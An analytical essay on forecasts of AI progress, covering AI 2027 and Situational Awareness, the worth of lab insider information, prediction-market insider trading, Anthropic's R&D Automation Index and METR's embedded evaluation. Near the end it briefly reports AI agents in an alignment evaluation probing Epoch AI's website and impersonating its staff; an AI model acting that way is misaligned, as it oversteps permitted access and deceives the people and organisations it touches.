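The team's forecasts of when AI will outperform the best engineers at coding have moved in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines, describes the changes in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved to late 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's to early 2032. In April 2026, both brought their medians forward by about a year and a half, partly because they now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. FutureSearch, which had been more cautious from the start, moved only from 2032 to 2031. After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project brought its timeline forward by another five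 months, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

These dates depend heavily on a single growth rate. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. That is 41 months at the slower rate and 30 at the faster one, so the new doubling time alone moves the date by 11 months. Anthropic has not publicly revised its forecast in this way, so outsiders can't tell how its view has changed.

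### Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness* (2024) is harder to classify as a lab forecast or an outside one, because Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote it shortly after leaving OpenAI and based his forecasts on public trends. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to improve by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year, which together give tenfold annual growth. On this basis he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

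Nathan Delisle checked the growth rates a year later and found them roughly right. Individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend, or about six months of progress at tenfold annual growth. Data centre investment has exceeded Aschenbrenner's expectations. His forecast for 2027 is still unresolved, and the evidence from Anthropic makes it look more plausible than it did a year ago.

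Aschenbrenner's clearest error was about competitors. He expected openly available models to fade as the leading American labs kept their best methods secret. But by mid-2026, models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were only about three to six months behind the best closed ones, and DeepSeek had made technical advances of its own. Working at OpenAI may have led Aschenbrenner to overrate the value of its secrets, though this is a guess.

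Reviewers have also had trouble judging timing. In March 2026, Jamie Harris thought AI revenue was well behind the figure of about $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched, with $60 billion as the most generous estimate. Revenue reached $100 billion four months later.

### Who speaks for a lab, and why

Amodei's forecasts may not be Anthropic's best internal estimate. Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic, Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, who expected powerful AI as early as the official forecast, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. In November 2026, the Anthropic researcher Tao Lin predicted that AI could surpass the best human experts in almost every field by early 2028, about a year later than the date Anthropic had published. UNIAN's *Доведеться жити на виплати* notes that he was giving his own view, not the company's.

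The heads of the labs also disagree with each other. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. In 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman expected human-level AI before January 2029, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it in three to five years. They define the goal differently, which explains part of the gap, but their forecasts should still be closer together if inside knowledge of a frontier lab showed when the goal would be reached.

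Anthropic's incentive to promise fast progress probably grew when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In a safety report, it has a reason to play progress down, because admitting that a model has reached a dangerous level can oblige it to act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic may have overstated progress in its policy announcement and understated it in its risk report. If so, neither document shows what its staff privately expected.

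Lab employees who forecast carefully may not be free to publish. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he was limited in what he could speculate about publicly while he worked at OpenAI. He wrote the sequel only after he left.

Outside forecasters have incentives too. A dramatic scenario attracts more readers and probably more donations than a dull one, and people who expect little to happen have less reason to publish forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it graded had overestimated AI's abilities, and warned that this selection effect was part of the reason. But accuracy is most of what a forecasting organisation has to offer, so the AI Futures Project has a stronger reason to grade itself in public than Anthropic, whose customers will keep buying Claude even if Amodei's dates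 are wrong.

Anthropic makes forecasts for its own use. The data it showed METR included forecasts of a future model's results, but Anthropic then removed the detailed description of that data from METR's public report.

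## What private access is worth to someone tracking AI

Outsiders can't tell how much they lost when Anthropic removed the description of its data from METR's report. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research tried to estimate what inside information is worth in general in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). His median guess was that seeing what a frontier lab's employees see would be as useful to him as learning today what he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now.

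The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been rising by about 15 points a year, or about 3 points every 2.5 months. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(2.5/4), or about 1.5, in 2.5 months. An insider would then know of models that can do 15-hour tasks when outsiders have only seen models that can do 10-hour tasks.

This lead is small compared with the errors in some public forecasts. Extending METR's original trend gave a time horizon almost four times too low, and a forecaster could have avoided much of that error with public data alone.

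### How Shlegeris reached his estimate

Shlegeris estimated the 2.5 months by judging how much more insiders knew in each of three areas. He thought the most important was how labs train models to behave safely, what goes wrong when they try, and how far one can trust the people in charge. Early knowledge of what new models can do came second, and secret algorithms and model designs came last. His total was close to the median answer of the lab staff he had asked, though he would like someone to run a proper survey.

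He was estimating how much the information helps with making AI go well, not how much it improves a forecast. Most of his first category is irrelevant to someone tracking capabilities, which would make access worth less than 2.5 months to them. But secret algorithms matter more to a forecaster than to him. He gives them little weight partly because he thinks they rarely affect safety, and he accepts that some matter for forecasting the economics of AI. It is unclear which effect is larger.

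He is also unusually well connected. He often talks to researchers at the labs and hears rumours, and some people have told him things that sounded like leaks of important secrets. Someone who relied on published material would gain more than he would from a job at a lab. Epoch AI and METR probably fall in between, since both have contacts at the labs.

Even an employee doesn't see everything, because labs restrict some information to certain teams. Shlegeris thinks that working at a lab as a technical employee would close more than half of the information gap between an outsider like him and the lab's chief executive. If the value of information grows in proportion to its amount, the chief executive is less than five months ahead of Shlegeris.

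### Secrets and surprises

Some of Shlegeris's examples involve much longer leads. OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training about seven months before it released the model. It kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months, counting from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name Q*. At the current pace, seven months of progress is about 9 ECI points, and ten months is about 12.

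The o1 case is the most important for forecasting, because OpenAI had the project at least five months before the acceleration usually attributed to reasoning models. Its staff therefore had a reason to expect a trend break before public benchmark scores showed one. To forecast the whole field, though, they also needed to know what other labs had. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method. Anyone forecasting from that assumption would have expected competing reasoning models too early.

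Another secret, the Chinchilla result, was useful for tracking the field as a whole. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew it before Google DeepMind published it in 2022, while outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI's flawed earlier scaling law.

Labs also learn what doesn't work. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. Knowing this would have helped forecasters, because at least one published scenario, by Josh Clymer, depended partly on such gains.

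In other cases insiders were as surprised as everyone else. The reaction to ChatGPT surprised even the people who had worked on it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most people, including employees of American labs, expected.

| Case | Who knew early | What the knowledge would have helped to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's abilities | OpenAI, by about 7 months | OpenAI's next model |
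| Reasoning models | OpenAI, by about 10 months | OpenAI's next model, and the field once others followed |
| Chinchilla result | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | The whole field |
| Limits of reinforcement learning on long tasks | OpenAI | The whole field |
| DeepSeek-V3's abilities | Few people at American labs | The whole field |
| Public reaction to ChatGPT | Apparently nobody | Effects on the world |

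These cases only partly fit Sevilla's remark about the forest and the trees. Insiders' advantage was clearest for their own next model, and being inside an American lab helped little with DeepSeek or the public. But the Chinchilla result concerned the whole field, and three labs had it before any outsider did.

Six cases that one person remembered can't show how often labs have useful secrets, partly because the list leaves out anything labs are still keeping secret. A commenter on the copy of Shlegeris's post on the forum LessWrong believed that labs had kept many trade secrets from the public, and that these spread between labs more easily than to developers of open models. The commenter also wrote that people inside a lab work on an idea for years before the lab knows it will succeed. If so, insiders can know which methods might cause the next trend break long before there is a model to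 keep secret, although many of those ideas will fail.

Shlegeris's main evidence against large hidden advances is that open-weight models aren't far behind closed models despite having less compute and worse data. He admits that developers probably trained many of the open-weight models on the outputs of closed ones. A developer can copy a model's abilities this way without learning how the original lab produced them, so the gap in methods may be wider than the gap in performance.

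Another commenter suggested that working at a lab could make some things harder to understand, because employees who are sure their lab has the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it. This resembles the overconfidence in secret information that researchers have found among people judging intelligence, but the commenter gave no example from an AI lab.

### Bets on release dates

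Prediction markets could provide harder evidence, because a trader with valuable inside information should make money. In one fairly well established case, OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that they had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, according to Wired reporting relayed by Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. However, Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes Wired as saying that OpenAI had not revealed the specific trades, so the employee may have bet on a model release or on something else.

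The evidence of insider trading on model releases is circumstantial. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, including bets on the release date of GPT-5, based on each account's age, trading history and bet sizes. In one cluster, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser within 40 hours of the announcement. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days before that date. Some of these traders may have been lucky or followed public rumours, and people are more likely to examine accounts that won.

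Prosecutors have also charged a Google software engineer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (May 2026) alleges that he used confidential Google data to bet on the prediction market Polymarket, risking about $2.75 million and making about $1.2 million. The announcement doesn't mention model releases.

Even a proven trade on private knowledge of a release date would show little about forecasting AI progress. At 15 ECI points a year, a week of progress is about 0.3 points. So although knowing that a model will come out this week instead of next week can be very profitable in a market on release dates, it makes almost no difference to a forecast of capability a year ahead.

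Insider trading can also pass information to outsiders, because informed bets move the price. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised his market for giving people a financial incentive to reveal what they know. An outside tracker could therefore learn from a sudden change in the odds. This source should become less useful as labs, prosecutors and some markets punish such trades.

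### Whether the gap is growing

Shlegeris expected the labs' advantage to shrink at first and perhaps grow later. Competition pushes them to release models soon after finishing them, so he doubted that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. But if one lab got well ahead, for instance because its AI was speeding up its research, it would have less reason to release anything. It could use its best model internally while the public had only an older one.

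The labs may also reveal less through the products they do release. Many now sell complete tools, such as coding agents, in which users can't always tell what the underlying model is doing. A good result might come from a better model or from better software around it, and an outsider testing the product can't easily tell which.

Claude Mythos Preview was closed to most outsiders but not completely secret. By Shlegeris's count, Anthropic published its test results about a month after deploying it internally, so the delay in learning the headline scores was shorter than 2.5 months. Most researchers waited much longer to test the model themselves, and had to rely on Anthropic's choice of tests and on the few outsiders with access.

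Google may have hidden bad news about Gemini 3.5 Pro. Varona (2026), in *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*, reports that an investor has accused Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a lawsuit of making the model seem on track when its training results were disappointing. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, Google's staff could have forecast the company's next model much better than outsiders could. Their advantage in predicting the best score in the field would have been smaller, because a setback at Google doesn't lower the score of whichever lab is ahead.

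The same gap in months can also matter more if AI progress speeds up. Before April 2024, when progress was about 8 ECI points a year, a 2.5-month lead amounted to less than 2 points. It now amounts to about 3, and at 30 points a year it would amount to about 6. Shlegeris similarly says that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, two months of information might cover far more progress than it does now.

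### What Anthropic measures about itself

Some facts about AI research are available only to the lab doing it. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, carries out. The data come from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

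Epoch AI designed the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. None of the August work was at AL5, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3.

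An outsider could extrapolate from these figures. If Claude led 1% of the work in February, the odds rose from 1:99 to 26:74 in six months, about a 35-fold increase. At that rate, Claude would lead over 90% of the work by about February 2027. But this forecast rests on only two dates, and a small change in how Anthropic defines "leads" could move it by months. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that labs have no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

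The index also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% is a share of working time, and the tasks Claude leads take no human time, staff would get through their work 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be smaller because people still have to supervise Claude, or larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, welcomed the data but thought people were reading too much into them. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving humans with the hard-to-define work between tasks, which would still limit the pace. He compares this to programming, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship products only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. He also worries that researchers who rely on the same few models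 will end up with similar ideas, so the field could gain less even if each researcher produces more.

The comparison with programming is a reasonable starting point, but later evidence from Anthropic counts somewhat against it. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to AI. If METR is right, automation has already done more than increase the number of tasks people finish.

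### Different conclusions from lab data

Access to private data helped METR explain a change in the trend, which is often harder than detecting one. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as saying that it could "confidently determine" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An outsider without that data couldn't have ruled this out, because no closed model from 2026 in Costa's list had a compute estimate.

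METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, however, and uses the lab's internal version of the capability index. Anthropic could have sped up without the whole field doing so, for instance if it had been behind before or if another lab slowed down. To find out whether the whole field sped up, METR would need similar data from the other frontier labs.

The futurist Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from what OpenAI and Google have published. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of the tasks that AI completes in real work at those companies with the length that outside forecasts imply. METR can't reliably measure the newest models, so Naam uses time horizons that forecasters have estimated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, these estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

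A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. The trackers' growth rate could still be right. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, while real research is messier. If that difference always made the time horizon 33 times shorter, the trackers' estimates would be too high but their trend would be right. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts did.

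Staff probably give better models harder and vaguer jobs of the same length, which may be another reason the internal figure has grown slowly. The success rate on two-hour tasks could then stay flat even as the models became much better. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, although its tasks may be less like real work. Naam's comparison is good evidence that time horizons shouldn't be read as the length of job a company can hand over to AI, but weaker evidence about how fast capability is growing.

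He made a related argument about self-improvement two months earlier. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimated that the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI would need to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. A simple way to picture this is to suppose that each gain in capability leads to a further gain r times as large. The total is then

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

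times the original gain, as long as r is less than 1. If the loop needs to be five times stronger to reach r = 1, then r is 0.2 and the feedback adds 25% to the original gain. If it needs to be ten times stronger, the feedback adds about 11%. Only when r reaches 1 do the gains stop shrinking.

On this view, AI can speed up research considerably without causing a runaway process, so METR's finding and Naam's conclusion don't strictly contradict each other. But a large speed-up makes a weak feedback loop harder to believe, and the loop's strength could change as AI takes over more of the work. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be the next to do so. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to Noahpinion, they accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further step has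 required more research spending than the one before.

METR's access led many forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, to expect faster progress. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought they should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the pace of their work in public. If he is right, METR's access mainly made the labs' statements easier to believe. That is still valuable, since a lab about to sell shares has an obvious reason to describe its progress as fast.

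### How outsiders gain access, and what it costs them

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic come closest to embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work within a lab and see its internal data. The lab still decides what they may publish. As Noahpinion points out, readers of METR's report have to guess a lot because the data aren't public. Evaluators who need permission to return may also hesitate to publish something embarrassing, though METR's criticism of Anthropic's July risk report suggests that access hasn't stopped it from speaking up. An evaluator at one lab also sees only that lab's data. Comparing several labs would require access to all of them and permission to combine the results.

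Laws could require labs to share information they might not volunteer. Shlegeris cites SB 53, a California law that requires companies to report every three months on risks from the models they use internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. But the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so they help a tracker only if the information becomes public. A company can also describe a risk without giving the benchmark scores or compute figures that a forecaster needs.

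Financial law may be more useful for tracking spending. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so it has to publish regular accounts, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Even without such accounts, Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. It also estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Outsiders should now be able to check some of these figures against Anthropic's accounts, though the accounts are unlikely to show how much compute went into each model.

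Some outsiders get money from the labs as well as information, which can make their work harder to trust. OpenAI can see 250 of the 300 FrontierMath problems it paid for. Epoch can check whether this gives OpenAI an unfair advantage by comparing a model's scores on those 250 problems and the other 50, but 50 problems are too few for a strong test. If a model's true success rate is 40% on both groups, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so an unfair advantage of 10 points could easily be mistaken for chance. This matters less for new models, because the best scores are now so high that they leave little room for an advantage. It still makes older scores harder to interpret, and the problem would arise again with any new benchmark that a lab paid for.

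Outside trackers with private access also have to keep confidential material safe. In October 2026, AI agents in an alignment evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch reported that the agents accessed no private data. A tracker that holds unpublished test questions or a lab's internal figures has more to lose from such an attack than one that uses only public sources.

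Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch's report on what AI might look like in 2030, even though it has its own researchers and can read Epoch's public data. It may have thought Epoch would produce a better forecast, or that readers would trust an outside organisation more. The sponsorship is still a reason for caution, since a lab raising or spending large sums benefits from a forecast that growth will continue.
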